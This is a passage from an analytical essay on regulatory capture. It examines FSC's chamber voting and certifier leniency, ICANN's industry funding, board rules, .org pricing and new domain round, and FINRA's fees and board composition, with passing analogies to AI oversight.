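Earthsight blames an industry veto for all three defeats. This is right for Motions 30 and 54, which cleared two-thirds overall and failed only in the economic chamber. Motion 5 would have failed even without a veto. Each chamber counts for a third of the overall result, so an even split in the economic chamber would have raised overall support only to about 59%, short of two-thirds.

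Motion 30 is the strongest evidence of capture. Some companies sell uncertified wood as certified, and tracking volumes would make this harder. Most members of the other two chambers wanted tracking, but a narrow majority of the economic chamber did not. Carpenter and Moss's test requires proof that industry acted, and the recorded vote provides some. It doesn't show motive, however, since a company that opposes fraud might still have thought the system too expensive.

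FSC's *Motions Outcome* confirms that the three motions failed but gives no vote counts. It describes Motion 54 more mildly, as "motivating" companies to raise their share of certified products. The dispute may therefore have been partly about what the motion would have required.

The most contested vote was on Motion 37, which passed. FSC had refused to certify plantations whose owners had created them by clearing natural forest after 1994. The motion moved the cut-off date to 2020. FSC UK's *FSC General Assembly 2022* presents it as a way to restore millions of hectares and remedy past harm, and praises its support across the chambers. Earthsight says the pulp and paper lobby had sought the change for years, and quotes a campaigner's warning that companies responsible for clearing Indonesian rainforest could regain FSC's label.

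By Earthsight's own figures, the motion won large majorities in all three chambers, including 90% of the environmental vote. Industry may have lobbied for it but couldn't have forced it through, so this example doesn't seem to support Earthsight's claim that industry controls the system.

The 90% may partly reflect which groups were still members. Greenpeace International left FSC in 2018, saying that FSC no longer fulfilled its mandate to protect forests and human rights, and Earthsight reports that many of the original environmental members have left too. The environmental chamber can lose FSC's harshest critics this way and still keep its third of the vote, because the remaining members take over the share of those who leave.

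Environmental and social members vetoed Motion 34, which 73% of the economic chamber supported. According to Earthsight, the motion would have let FSC expel members for denigrating the organization, including those who had signed an open letter calling for reform. It might have passed if every member's vote had counted equally and economic members had held a large majority.

### Panama, 2025

At the next assembly, in Panama in October 2025, members passed a motion on volume tracking proposed by a company, Kingfisher. Robinson (2025), who runs the certifier Soil Association Certification, explains in *FSC General Assembly 2025* that sellers would report each sale of certified material online and buyers would confirm it. Members approved an assessment and a plan for introducing the system by 2030, so the veto in Bali delayed tracking by at least three years.

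Another motion settled a ten-year dispute over logging in large undisturbed forests. Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests prompts* reports that the proposer was an individual member of the environmental chamber who wanted to allow logging there under clear conditions. One argument was that if FSC-certified companies stayed out, uncertified companies or illegal loggers would move in. The need for broad agreement can delay a change for years, but it doesn't always prevent compromise.

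Members passed 16 of the 42 motions, rejected 20 and didn't vote on six. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* lists the ones that passed. The rejected motions included Motion 25, on the integrity of certification; Motion 26, on auditors' expertise and oversight; and Motion 23, which sought more control over independent bodies that FSC had created. The public results don't show how each chamber voted, so an outsider can't tell whether industry blocked these motions.

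Some companies evidently want better audits, perhaps because a careless auditor helps their less scrupulous competitors. Motion 26, *Improving Auditor Competence and Audit Quality in FSC Certification* (Duhesme, 2025), came from the economic chamber and was seconded by members of the other two. Writing on behalf of ATIBT, a tropical timber association, Duhesme proposed clearer skill requirements and more training for auditors. In a flyer, ATIBT complained of poor oversight of subcontractors and of audits done without the right expertise.

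The evidence of industry opposition is clearer for Motion 28, on how companies remedy past harm. In *Motion 28 at FSC General Assembly risks stalling remedy progress* (2025), Soeprihanto, the secretary-general of an association of Indonesian forest companies, urged members not to add new requirements. The motion failed, but that doesn't show the appeal changed any votes.

Members also rejected a motion to create a fourth chamber for Indigenous peoples, and another to change the balance between individuals and organizations. If all four chambers had equal shares of the vote, each existing chamber's share would fall from 33% to 25%, and a majority in each would have to approve the change. The voting rules that make it hard for industry to take over FSC also make it hard to give a new group equal power.

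### What the forest pays, and to whom

FSC's statutes allow income from trademark licenses, grants and donations, membership dues, investments, and charges for products and services. FSC may take money from companies if it comes without conditions that would affect FSC's independence, but the statutes don't limit the share of its income that can come from any one source. FSC also charges a yearly administration fee linked to certificates, and FSC (2024) lists a revised fee policy that took effect in January 2025.

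FSC earns more when more companies use its label, so it has a financial reason to keep certification attractive. It also has a reason to protect the label's reputation. Most individual forests contribute very little to its income. Isman (2024), in *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification*, puts FSC's own fee for a median-sized certified forest at $55 to $160. The median forest in Isman's survey of certified forests paid its certifier about $7,400 a year, at least 46 times as much.

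The forest company pays the certifier under a separate contract between the two. FSC doesn't choose the certifier or set the price. The certifier audits the forest every year and does a more thorough audit every five years. If it reports five or more major violations, such as inadequate monitoring of endangered species, it must suspend the certificate. If it reports fewer, it checks after three months whether the company has corrected them.

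The rules leave the certifier some discretion. For instance, it has to check only a certain number of criteria in each audit and has some freedom to choose which ones. The company can move to another certifier in any year once it has corrected its major violations, although a second move within five years requires an extra full audit.

In Isman's data, forest companies switched certifiers in only 3% of yearly choices. This could mean that certifiers have little to fear from displeasing a client, or that clients stay because their certifiers are lenient.

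The separate contract also affects who answers for a bad certificate. When Earthsight asked about problems with a company in Brazil, FSC replied that certification decisions rest with the certifier. A buyer may trust a product because of FSC's label, but a certifier paid by the forest company decided that the forest qualified for the label.

### Who checks the certifiers

FSC's accreditation body, Assurance Services International (ASI), licenses the certifiers. FSC is ASI's only shareholder, but Isman reports that FSC delegated "full business control" to ASI's supervisory board in 2017. ASI reviews certifiers' documents and inspects each certifier at least once a year. It also watches some forest audits, or back-checks them by visiting the forest afterward and comparing its findings with the certifier's report.

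ASI can suspend a certifier worldwide or in one region. Between 2010 and 2020 it suspended two. One lost its accreditation worldwide for a few months in 2016 and 2017. ASI suspended the other in 2011, and that certifier is permanently barred from Brazil. Clients of a suspended certifier have six months to find another, so a suspension can cost a certifier far more than one client's fee.

Inspections seem to change what auditors report. In Isman's data, ASI inspected about 3% of audits, and auditors reported roughly twice as many violations in those audits as in the others. The estimate adjusts for many differences between forests, but ASI may still choose audits where it expects problems. If inspection itself causes the increase, the other 97% of audits probably miss many violations that the same certifiers could have found.

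Complaints can also lead to an inspection, though sometimes a late one. ASI's *FSC SCS Assessment Detail* describes an on-site check in Australia in mid-2025 that followed a complaint about the certifier SCS. One of the audits the check covered dated from November 2023, 19 months earlier, and evidence of a logging violation could easily disappear in that time.

In the motion, Duhesme complained that FSC has limited influence over ASI and asked FSC to seek a more active role. More influence would let FSC act when inspections are weak. But it would also give forest companies, which hold a third of the votes, a say over the body that inspects their auditors. Limiting FSC's influence over ASI therefore has some value, provided someone else checks ASI's work.

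Isman's thesis also includes a theoretical model of accreditation, from which Isman concludes that accreditors should not be profit-maximizing companies. In the model, accreditation benefits society only if buyers are sophisticated or accreditation is compulsory. FSC meets the second condition because certifiers cannot issue FSC certificates without ASI's approval.

Accreditation has not prevented scandals. Earthsight has linked FSC-certified wood to illegal logging in Ukraine and Russia. Isman also notes that Greenpeace International criticized lax certification in 2021, as did the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2023, the year of its Deforestation Inc. investigation. Investigators look for bad cases, so scandals can show that certifiers sometimes fail but not how often.

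### What leniency is worth to a forest company

Isman's main study estimates how much certifiers differ and how much forest companies value leniency. It follows forests that held an FSC certificate for at least one year between 2015 and 2019, in regions that together have about a third of all FSC certificates. Its 6,250 yearly observations record whether the forest was certified, which certifier the company chose and, for most certified years, how many major violations the certifier reported.

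Nobody observes the true number of violations, so Isman compares certifiers with each other, adjusting for characteristics such as the forest's size, country and type, and for the possibility that managers of worse forests choose more lenient certifiers. After these adjustments, the most lenient certifier reports only about a third as many violations as the strictest, and even the strictest may miss many.

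The study then models the market in three stages. First, certifiers set their prices. Next, forest companies decide whether to seek certification and from whom. Finally, the chosen certifiers report some share of the violations. Companies know roughly how strict each certifier is, so their choices reveal how much they would pay to avoid a strict one.

On average, a company would pay over $4,000 more a year for a certifier that reports one standard deviation fewer violations. That is about 40% of the average certification fee and half of the average net benefit of certification. Companies would pay about as much to avoid changing certifiers. This reluctance to switch limits how much existing clients move to more lenient certifiers, but it doesn't protect a strict certifier when a new client first chooses one.

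The study also simulates what would happen if FSC enforced its standard more strictly. Stricter enforcement makes each forest manager correct more violations, but it also leads more managers to give up their certificates. Suppose 100 managers each correct two violations a year, or 200 in total. If stricter audits lead 20 to leave and the remaining 80 correct three each, the total rises to 240. If much stricter audits lead 65 to leave and the remaining 35 correct five each, the total falls to 175.

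Isman finds the same pattern in a simulation that raises minimum strictness by 10% to 500%. Total corrections across all forests, including those that leave, stay above the current level until the increase reaches about 250%. FSC could therefore be considerably stricter before departures outweighed the benefits.

In practice FSC can't simply decide how strict a certifier is, but ASI can suspend the most lenient one. Isman estimates that removing the most lenient certifier would cut participation by almost 6% but raise total quality by 2.5%. Forest companies and certifiers would lose nearly $1 million, while society as a whole would gain about $23 million. The $23 million figure is the least reliable because it depends on what consumers say in surveys about the value of FSC certification.

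The simulations have two other important limits. They measure quality by the number of major violations reported, so a missing piece of safety equipment counts as much as excessive logging. They also treat each certifier's strictness as fixed rather than as something it chooses to help it win clients. If a suspension frightened the remaining certifiers into being stricter, both the improvement and the number of departures could be larger than Isman estimates.

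Another study in the thesis supports the idea that strict rules drive companies away. After FSC changed its standard in 2014 to protect large undisturbed forests, Russian logging areas that contained such forest became less likely to get or keep a certificate than areas without it. The study found signs that the change helped conserve undisturbed forest in certified areas, but no reduction in tree loss within that forest.

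### The proposal to assign auditors

A more direct remedy would be for FSC to assign certifiers and pay them from a common fund, much as Gujarat did with its pollution auditors.

In 2017, FSC's members passed Motion 61, which called for a review of threats to the integrity of the system. Earthsight reports that the discussions behind it centered on companies paying certifiers directly and the "race to the bottom" this created. FSC commissioned a report, which acknowledged the threat and recommended more research into "how deep and how widespread" the problems were. Members discussed the report in 2021 without reaching a decision. In that discussion, FSC gave two reasons for not changing how auditors are paid: fewer companies might take part, and certification might cost more.

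Isman's results show that the first concern is reasonable. Unlike Gujarat's plants, a forest company can legally drop out or move to a less demanding scheme. The results also suggest that moderate tightening would do more good than harm. But Isman didn't simulate assignment, and companies might dislike losing their choice of certifier for reasons other than leniency, such as language or local knowledge.

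Cost is a weaker objection to pooled funding itself, since forest companies already pay for their audits and could pay into a common fund instead. Assigning auditors to companies would add administrative work and might make auditors travel farther. Better audits would also take more time, but that would be true of any reform that worked.

FSC could test both objections with a trial. It could randomly assign certifiers to companies that volunteer in one region and keep fees at their current level. It could then compare how many violations are reported and how many companies leave FSC with the figures for similar forests elsewhere. The volunteers might be better run than average, so the trial would probably understate how many companies would leave if assignment became compulsory.

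The reforms since 2021 have left the contract between certifier and client mostly unchanged. Duhesme's failed motion proposed better auditors and closer supervision, but not a change in who pays them. FSC lists another 2025 motion, to regulate subcontracted certification services, as withdrawn. FSC's *New public guidance from ASI on strengthening integrity in certification practices* describes advice to certifiers on problems such as auditors who hide conflicts of interest. The advice followed an FSC-funded 2024 study of certification in China. The guidance may help a certifier catch a dishonest employee, but it doesn't address the certifier's own interest in keeping a client.

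Volume tracking could do more for the supply chain, because buyers who confirm each sale would expose false claims no matter who paid the auditor. It wouldn't help much inside the forest, where buyers can't see whether a company logged too close to a river or ignored a village's objections. There, FSC still depends on an auditor that the company can replace without consulting any of the three chambers. A body that certified AI refund agents would have the same weakness if it gave shops and customers two-thirds of the votes on the standard but let developers choose who tested their agents.

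## ICANN: a multistakeholder body funded by the domain name industry

ICANN decides which internet domain endings, such as .com and .org, may exist, who runs them and on what terms. It depends on the industry for money even more heavily than most certifiers do, but companies that run or sell domains can't threaten to switch to a competitor, as a forest company can with its certifier.

When a bakery buys a .com address, it pays a registrar, a company that sells domain names. The registrar passes about $10 a year to Verisign, the registry that keeps the master list of .com names. Verisign needs a contract with ICANN to run .com, and that contract limits what Verisign can charge. The registrar needs ICANN's accreditation, which requires it to act on reports of fraud, among other duties. ICANN also decides how many other endings can compete with .com. It does all this through contracts because,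 as its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) state, it has no regulatory authority from any government. The same bylaws list "avoiding capture" among ICANN's core values.

### Where the money comes from

ICANN's *Finance and Planning Update* (2026) puts funding for the year to June 2027 at $165 million. BTW Media's *ICANN's budget dependence on domain names* calculates that 98.1% of this comes from registries and registrars of generic (non-country) domains. Most of it comes from a charge on each name. For each year of a registration or renewal, the registry pays ICANN about 26 cents and the registrar pays 20 cents. Registries also pay a fixed fee for each domain they run, and registrars pay for accreditation.

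Verisign is ICANN's largest single payer. In the second half of 2023, registry and registrar transaction fees both fell roughly $1 million short of ICANN's budget. Domain Incite's *ICANN spends $5 million more than planned in first fiscal half* says the shortfalls were likely linked to shrinking .com sales. In the models of leniency, relying on one large client is dangerous for a certifier. But Verisign can't move .com to a competing body, so ICANN has almost no chance of losing it as a client. ICANN can't easily drop Verisign either, because the .com contract gives Verisign a right of renewal unless it commits a serious breach.

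Even a company that can't leave the body overseeing it can offer that body extra money. In 2020 ICANN amended the .com contract to let Verisign raise its price by up to 7% in four of every six years. The US government had already accepted these increases in 2018. At the same time as the amendment, Verisign agreed to give ICANN $20 million over five years for work on internet security. One 7% rise was worth roughly $80 million a year to Verisign. The government's earlier decision makes it hard to argue that the $20 million bought the price rises, but a body worried about appearances would have kept the payment separate from the price change. The payments have ended, and ICANN's 2027 budget includes none.

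Registrars have an unusual power to reject some of the fees they pay ICANN. ICANN's board sets these variable fees, but registrars that together pay two-thirds of all registrar fees must approve them, which gives the largest registrars the most influence. Fessenden (2026), an ICANN vice president, told registrars in July that they had approved the fees for 2027. The power is limited because ICANN can collect the money from registries if registrars refuse.

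ICANN's deeper dependence is on the size of the market. When its funding stopped growing, ICANN laid off staff in May 2024 and froze pay (ICANN, 2025), so its employees are better off when people buy more domain names. BTW Media argues that this kind of dependence shapes what an organization pays attention to without anyone giving an instruction, but doesn't prove misconduct. Both points seem right. Because ICANN collects a fee per name, it has a reason to want more names sold, but a much weaker reason to favor one registry over another.

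### Who chooses the board and who votes on policy

ICANN's board has 16 voting directors. A nominating committee picks eight. The groups representing network addresses, country-code domains and generic domains pick two each, and the group representing individual users picks one. The chief executive has the last seat. Registries and registrars of generic domains have two of the nominating committee's 15 votes, and their house of the policy council chooses one director. Their direct influence on the board is small, although the managers of country domains such as .uk, who also pick directors, are in a similar business.

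Directors must act as individuals, not as delegates of whoever chose them. Each must declare relevant business ties at least once a year, and none may vote on a matter in which they have a "material and direct financial interest".

The industry is stronger in the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), which writes policy for generic domains. The GNSO's council votes in two houses.

| House | Members | Votes |
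|---|---|---|
| Contracted parties | Registries | 3 |
| | Registrars | 3 |
| | Appointee of the nominating committee | 1 |
| Non-contracted parties | Commercial users, such as trademark owners and internet providers | 6 |
| | Noncommercial users | 6 |
| | Appointee of the nominating committee | 1 |

A policy that puts new duties on registries or registrars generally needs a supermajority of the council, which is either two-thirds of each house or three-quarters of one house and more than half of the other. If the policy gets that supermajority, the board must adopt it unless more than two-thirds of the directors vote that it would be against the interests of ICANN or its community.

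Suppose the council votes on a rule that registrars must suspend fraudulent sites within a day. All 13 members of the non-contracted house support it, as does the appointee in the contracted house, but the registries and registrars vote no. The rule fails with 14 of 20 votes because it has only one of the seven in the contracted house. If the registries change sides, it has four of those seven and passes. Registries and registrars can therefore block a policy together, but neither group can block one alone when everyone else agrees.

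FSC's economic chamber has a similar veto, but FSC's members vote on the whole standard. The GNSO's balanced council, however, has no say over the prices that registries charge, the issue on which registries have the most money at stake. ICANN's staff negotiate those prices in each registry's contract, and noncommercial users can send comments but have no vote.

### The Empowered Community

Until October 1, 2016, the US government had a contract with ICANN for its central technical work and could, in principle, have given that work to someone else. When the contract ended, ICANN's participants got new powers over the board to replace the government's. They use these powers through the Empowered Community, which has five members: the GNSO, the equivalent bodies for country domains and network addresses, a committee of governments, and a committee for individual users.

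The Empowered Community has nine powers, according to ICANN's *What Are the Empowered Community Powers?* It can remove a single director or recall the whole board except the chief executive. It can also reject budgets, as BTW Media's *The empowered community that is not a member* notes, and must approve changes to ICANN's most basic rules. According to Domain Incite, a decision usually needs at least three members in favor and no more than one against, though some need four in favor. The industry shares one of the five votes with everyone else in the GNSO, so it cannot carry or block a decision by itself.

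Even that one vote was disputed. According to the GNSO's *Bylaws Drafting Team Final Report* (2016), three groups representing trademark owners, internet providers and business users objected to letting the GNSO's council exercise the new powers under its existing voting structure. Their objection is understandable, because registries and registrars control one of the council's two houses.

The Empowered Community has approved changes to the bylaws and formally appoints directors every year, but it doesn't appear to have ever rejected a budget or removed a director. Each year's budget takes effect only after a period in which members can petition against it. The board adopted the 2027 budget on May 3, 2026, and it took effect on schedule in July.

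The Empowered Community's power to reject bylaw changes can affect the ICANN board's decisions even when it isn't used. Murphy (2024), in *ICANN to kill auction fund bylaws change*, reports that the board wanted a bylaw allowing ICANN to switch off its accountability procedures in certain circumstances. The immediate purpose was to protect a $220 million grant program from lawsuits by disappointed applicants, but the wording went much further. When directors saw that the Empowered Community wouldn't approve the broad version, the board prepared to fall back on one covering only the grants. The threat of government enforcement in DeMarzo and colleagues' model similarly works best when nobody has to carry it out.

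The power to remove directors is suited to a board that has gone badly wrong, but it is of little use against a series of decisions that each favor the industry slightly. Regular outside reviews of ICANN's performance would be better at revealing such a pattern. CADE's *ICANN Board approves funding changes and review reform measures* reports that in May 2026 the board approved a temporary pause in the requirement to start some of these reviews, because reviews were overlapping and ICANN was slow to carry out their recommendations.

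### Independent review

Anyone harmed by an ICANN decision can challenge it through the Independent Review Process, in which three outside panelists decide whether ICANN broke its own bylaws. ICANN and the challenger each pick one panelist, and those two pick the third. All three are meant to come from a standing panel of at least seven legal experts. Community groups nominate the experts, and the board can't unreasonably refuse to confirm them. The experts serve five-year terms, and ICANN can remove them only for causes such as corruption or fraud, so they can rule against ICANN without risking their positions.

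The panel examines the facts afresh, but it can't replace the board's reasonable business judgment with its own where the board was exercising its duties as a board. It is therefore easier for the panel to find that ICANN decided something in secret, or without considering what it should have, than to find that ICANN decided wrongly.

The challengers are often companies that want a domain. In 2017 a panel ruled for Amazon. The board had refused the company's application for .amazon after governments objected, and the panel found that the board should have examined the governments' reasons for itself. The process gave ICANN's decisions useful protection from undue government influence in that case, but it is less likely to help people who each lose a little. The bakery could argue that a $1 price rise had harmed it, but it would never hire lawyers over that amount.

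### A chair's next job

On June 20, 2011, the board voted 13 to 1, with two abstentions, to approve a program that would let companies apply for almost any new domain ending, such as .app or .bank. The board's chair, Peter Dengate Thrush, had pressed for a decision. The chair's term ended later that week, and within a few weeks Dengate Thrush became executive chairman of Top Level Domain Holdings, a company set up to apply for and run new domains.

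The program would have passed easily without the chair's vote, but a chair also influences when a question comes to a vote and how closely the board examines objections. Still, the board had been working toward the program for years, and many people with no job in prospect supported it. The case shows how exposed the board was to a conflict of interest, but it doesn't establish that a conflict changed the decision.

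In December 2011 the board resolved that directors who approved an application for a new domain could not work for a company involved with that domain for the next 12 months. In March 2012 Rod Beckstrom, then ICANN's chief executive, complained publicly that too many of its leaders came from the industry it was supposed to coordinate. In April the board handed decisions about the new domain program to a committee of directors without conflicts.

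The 12-month rule wouldn't have stopped Dengate Thrush, because he had voted on the program and not on any application. The bylaws' ban on voting with a direct financial interest wouldn't have stopped him either, since the hope of a job isn't yet a financial interest. A rule aimed at this case would bar directors, for a year or two after a major decision, from joining any company that stood to gain from it. But fewer people would then be willing to serve, and ICANN needs directors who understand the business. The committee may have been the more useful reform because it dealt with conflicts before the vote.

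### The price and sale of .org

Many charities and community groups use .org addresses. The .org registry is run by the Public Interest Registry (PIR), a nonprofit belonging to another nonprofit, the Internet Society. Until 2019, PIR's contract with ICANN capped increases in its wholesale price at 10% a year.

That spring ICANN proposed to renew the contract without the cap. More than 3,000 people and organizations sent comments, nearly all opposed. ICANN's staff signed the new contract on June 30 anyway, without a board vote. ICANN said that it wanted .org on the same standard contract as newer domains, which had no caps, and that competition among more than a thousand domain endings would restrain prices.

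The argument works for a new customer, who can choose .org or something cheaper, but a charity that has printed its address on leaflets for 15 years can't switch as easily. With about ten million .org names, each dollar added to the annual price would bring the registry about $10 million a year. PIR said it had no plans for large increases, and customers could renew for up to ten years at the old price.

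In November 2019 the Internet Society announced that it would sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The deal would turn the registry into a business with $360 million of debt and owners expecting a return. Fadi Chehadé, a former ICANN chief executive, had advised Ethos. Nonprofits campaigned against the sale, and Ethos offered to limit average price rises to 10% a year for eight years.

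The sale needed ICANN's consent. ICANN asked for more information and put off its decision several times. On April 15, 2020, California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, who oversees nonprofits incorporated in the state, including ICANN, urged it to refuse and indicated that the state might act to protect the nonprofit community. The board refused on April 30, citing the debt and the change from a registry with a public purpose to one that would have to serve its investors.

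ICANN's defenders can fairly cite the board's decision to turn down a registry and a billion-dollar buyer as evidence of its independence from industry, but the decision came two weeks after a letter from an official with power over ICANN. It is impossible to know what the board would have done without the letter. Outside supervision probably helped, and ICANN was still subject to some after the federal government withdrew.

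The refusal did not restore the price caps. Namecheap, a large registrar, had used the Independent Review Process to challenge their removal from .org and two other domains. In December 2022 the panel found that ICANN had broken its bylaws, mainly by not making the decision openly, but it did not reinstate the caps. Namecheap buys names from registries and sells them to the public, so it had its own interest in low wholesale prices. Customers benefited from having a company on their side that could afford a case lasting almost three years.

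The removal of the caps largely meets two of Carpenter and Moss's three tests for capture. ICANN's bylaws say that it must act for the benefit of the public, which gives a benchmark, and the change helped a registry at the expense of existing customers. But good evidence that the industry brought the change about is missing. ICANN's staff may simply have preferred one standard contract to many special ones.

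### Clients without names

Anyone can join ICANN's policy discussions, and lawyers and consultants often do so on behalf of clients. Participants had to file a statement of interest saying whom they worked for, but lawyers could leave out a client's name if professional ethics forbade naming it. For example, a lawyer could argue in a working group for weaker objections to new domains without disclosing that the client had applied for 30 of them. Knowing this would change how other members judged the argument.

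ICANN proposed to close this gap with a code that would bar people from taking part if they couldn't disclose their clients. Domain Incite reports that registries, registrars and governments mostly supported the change, while lawyers in private practice opposed it. The group for trademark owners argued that naming clients would violate the clients' human rights, according to another Domain Incite report.

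The board adopted the code on September 14, 2025. Its opening ties ICANN's legitimacy to how participants behave (ICANN, 2025). Under the code, a lawyer who does not disclose a client cannot take part in the discussion. The rule covers speeches at public meetings as well as policy work (Murphy, 2025). It goes further than the disclosures in the coin-jar experiments, where advisers who had admitted a conflict could carry on advising.

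Registries and registrars gave up little by supporting the disclosure rule. Verisign's interests were already well known, whereas some of the industry's opponents had been speaking for clients nobody could identify. The rule is still defensible, since applicants for new domains can also hire lawyers to speak for them. A bigger weakness is that the code relies on people to admit they have a client. In ICANN's *Board Engagement with the Community* (2026), a transcript from May, the board called the code a central priority and was still asking community groups what effect it had had.

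### The new round of domains

In April 2026, ICANN opened its first round of applications for new domain endings since 2012. It had 1,610 applications as of November 17, according to CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation*. The standard fee is $227,000, so the applications would bring in up to $365 million before discounts and refunds, more than twice ICANN's ordinary yearly funding. ICANN keeps this money separate from its operating budget and intends it to cover the cost of the round, which it had budgeted at $384 million assuming 2,000 applications.

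The lasting effect on income will come later, from the fixed fee that every new domain pays, currently $25,750 a year. Of the 1,610 applications, 901 have no direct competitor, and the other 709 fall into 226 groups competing for the same or similar endings. If every uncontested application succeeded and each group produced one winner, ICANN would gain 1,127 domains and about $29 million a year, or 18% of its present funding. Some applicants will fail or withdraw, so the true figure will be lower. ICANN prudently leaves the new domains out of its five-year projections.

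More registries would make ICANN less dependent on Verisign, but perhaps not by much. ICANN's *Application Statistics* (2026) shows that the 1,615 applications first published in October came from only 481 applicants. CircleID's *After the Close* reports that one company, Link Freedom Group, says it submitted more than 300 applications. If 300 succeeded, the company would owe ICANN nearly $8 million a year in fixed fees alone.

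ICANN also earns money from contested names, which it auctions when competitors can't resolve a conflict under the rules. In the 2012 round, rivals often held private auctions instead and shared the proceeds among the losers. ICANN has now banned private settlements, so it will receive more of the money. The ban hurts speculators who apply in the hope of being paid to withdraw, but it gives ICANN a direct financial interest in contested names. ICANN has limited the temptation by using the earlier auction money, $241 million of which remained in April 2026, for grants rather than salaries.

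The round gives ICANN and prospective registries a shared interest in expansion. The costs fall partly on others, such as a company that feels it must register its trademark under dozens of new domain endings to keep impostors out. Demand for new domains may well justify the program, but ICANN collects a fixed fee for every ending, so it benefits even if hardly anyone uses them.

### Does the industry control ICANN?

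Jongen and Scholte surveyed more than 400 people involved in ICANN. In *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (2021), they found fairly high confidence in the organization overall, generally strongest among those closest to its center. In *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance* (2022), they found that many participants saw large inequalities of influence, for instance between rich and poor regions or between native English speakers and others, and considered them a problem. Yet people who saw such inequalities mostly had about as much confidence in ICANN as people who didn't.

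These results are better evidence about whether ICANN will last than about whether industry has captured it. People who had given up on ICANN were less likely to be in the survey, and insiders could approve of a captured body. And the inequalities in the second article concern region, language, gender, race and age, so they don't show whether registries get the decisions they want even when those decisions harm the public.

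The industry probably doesn't fully control ICANN, which has decided against it several times. In 2025 ICANN raised its fees, by 3% for registries and by ending a 10% discount that registrars had received since 2010. It also refused the sale of .org and banned private settlements. Registries and registrars disagree with each other too, and are often on opposite sides of price negotiations, as the Namecheap case shows.

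But the industry has mostly lost on matters where ICANN could act without its agreement. When ICANN wanted to require registries and registrars to do more against domains used for phishing and malware, it needed them to approve changes to their contracts. They voted in favor, and the new duties took effect in April 2024. The changes were probably good for the public, but the companies had negotiated them and could have refused them. Users had no equivalent vote when ICANN removed the price caps on .org.

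The evidence therefore supports a narrow worry about ICANN's contracts, but not a general charge that registries and registrars have captured the organization. ICANN's staff negotiate these contracts with the companies that fund their budget, which grows with the market. Giving users more seats on the GNSO's council would not change that. If the board had to vote publicly and publish its reasons before any contract raised or removed a price limit, the decision would at least rest with people the Empowered Community can remove.

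## FINRA: industry self-regulation under a government supervisor

Like ICANN, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) gets most of its income from companies that can't switch to a rival overseer. But FINRA also answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can rewrite its rules and cancel its punishments. Lawyers for investors complain that brokers still have too much influence over FINRA, and some brokers complain that it uses government power without the constitutional limits on government.

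### How FINRA works

A retired teacher who gives a broker $100,000 to invest usually can't tell whether the advice is good or just earns the broker a bigger commission. FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects the firms they work for and punishes violations. It oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people.

Firms have almost no choice about joining FINRA. Congress made membership in a self-regulatory organization compulsory for virtually all securities traders in 1983, according to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc* (2024). FINRA is now the only registered association they can join, so a firm it expels has to stop trading. In the leniency inequality, the chance that an unhappy client leaves is therefore close to zero.

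In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations, or about three for every ten firms, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). It also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations that began with a specific concern. It barred 187 people from the industry, suspended 235 and expelled one firm.

FINRA's enforcement staff bring disciplinary cases before a FINRA panel, which may include people from member firms. A firm that loses can appeal to a second FINRA body, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The SEC examines the evidence for itself and can change or cancel the punishment.

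The SEC also controls FINRA's rules. Since 1975, FINRA and its predecessor have had to submit rule changes for SEC approval, and the SEC can add to or delete from the rules on its own initiative. This power gives FINRA a reason to act before the government does, as in DeMarzo and colleagues' model.

### Fees, fines and rebates

FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating revenue of $1.62 billion, after rebates to members.

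| Source | Amount | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory fees | $1,089 million | 67% | Charges based mainly on a firm's revenue, trading and number of brokers |
| User fees | $420 million | 26% | Services such as registration, qualification tests and arbitration |
| Contract services | $114 million | 7% | Mostly market surveillance and other work for stock exchanges |

Unlike ICANN's registrars, FINRA's members can't vote down the fees they pay. FINRA's board approves any fee change and files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment.

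Fines are a much smaller source of money. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* puts them at $74.2 million. FINRA sets its operating budget on the assumption that it will collect no fines, and employees' pay doesn't depend on them. The board or its finance committee must approve any use of the money, which can go only toward four purposes: one-off investments in better oversight or compliance, education and training, projects that new legal or audit requirements make necessary, and rebuilding low reserves.

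These limits reduce the temptation to fine firms for money but don't remove it. In 2025 FINRA had $84.9 million of spending that qualified for fine money, but fines fell $10.7 million short, so it covered the rest from reserves and surplus income. Another $10 million in fines would have let it keep $10 million of that money. An overseer that profits from fines has a reason to be too harsh, so the limits mostly protect brokers and do little to protect investors from leniency.

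FINRA has enough money in reserve that it could survive a long dispute with the firms that fund it. Its reserves stood at about $2.3 billion at the end of 2025, roughly a year and a half of planned spending. They came mainly from the sale of the Nasdaq stock market, which FINRA's predecessor had owned.

FINRA rebated $50 million to its members in 2025 and another $100 million in March 2026, after collecting more in fees than it expected. Its staff fell from about 4,200 to 3,700 during 2025, and its 2026 operating budget is 10% smaller than the previous year's. FINRA says the cuts come from a reorganization that will make it more efficient, and that a nonprofit should aim to break even. Both reasons are plausible, but members benefit from lower fees even if a smaller staff catches less misconduct. FINRA could have used part of the surplus to hire examiners.

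### Eleven public governors

Thomas (2026) counts 12 public and 10 industry governors on FINRA's board in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, one of several plans to copy FINRA for AI. That matches the 23-member board FINRA described in September 2024, but FINRA's board page now lists 22 seats: 11 public, 10 industry and one for the chief executive. In a 2025 announcement, FINRA still called the public seats a majority of the 22, although 11 is exactly half.

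The lost seat could matter in a close vote. If all 22 governors vote and a simple majority decides, the public governors need one vote from outside their group, and the industry governors need two. The chair, Scott Curtis, is an industry governor and the chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial, a large brokerage.

Members elect seven of the industry governors by firm size. Firms with 500 or more registered brokers and other staff choose three, mid-size firms choose one, and firms with 150 or fewer choose three. In April 2026 there were 156 large firms and 2,847 small ones, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), so each large-firm governor represents 52 firms and each small-firm governor represents 949. Dividing the seats by size prevents small firms from filling all seven, which they could do if every firm had one vote in a single election. It also prevents the largest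 firms from dominating, which they probably would if votes followed revenue.

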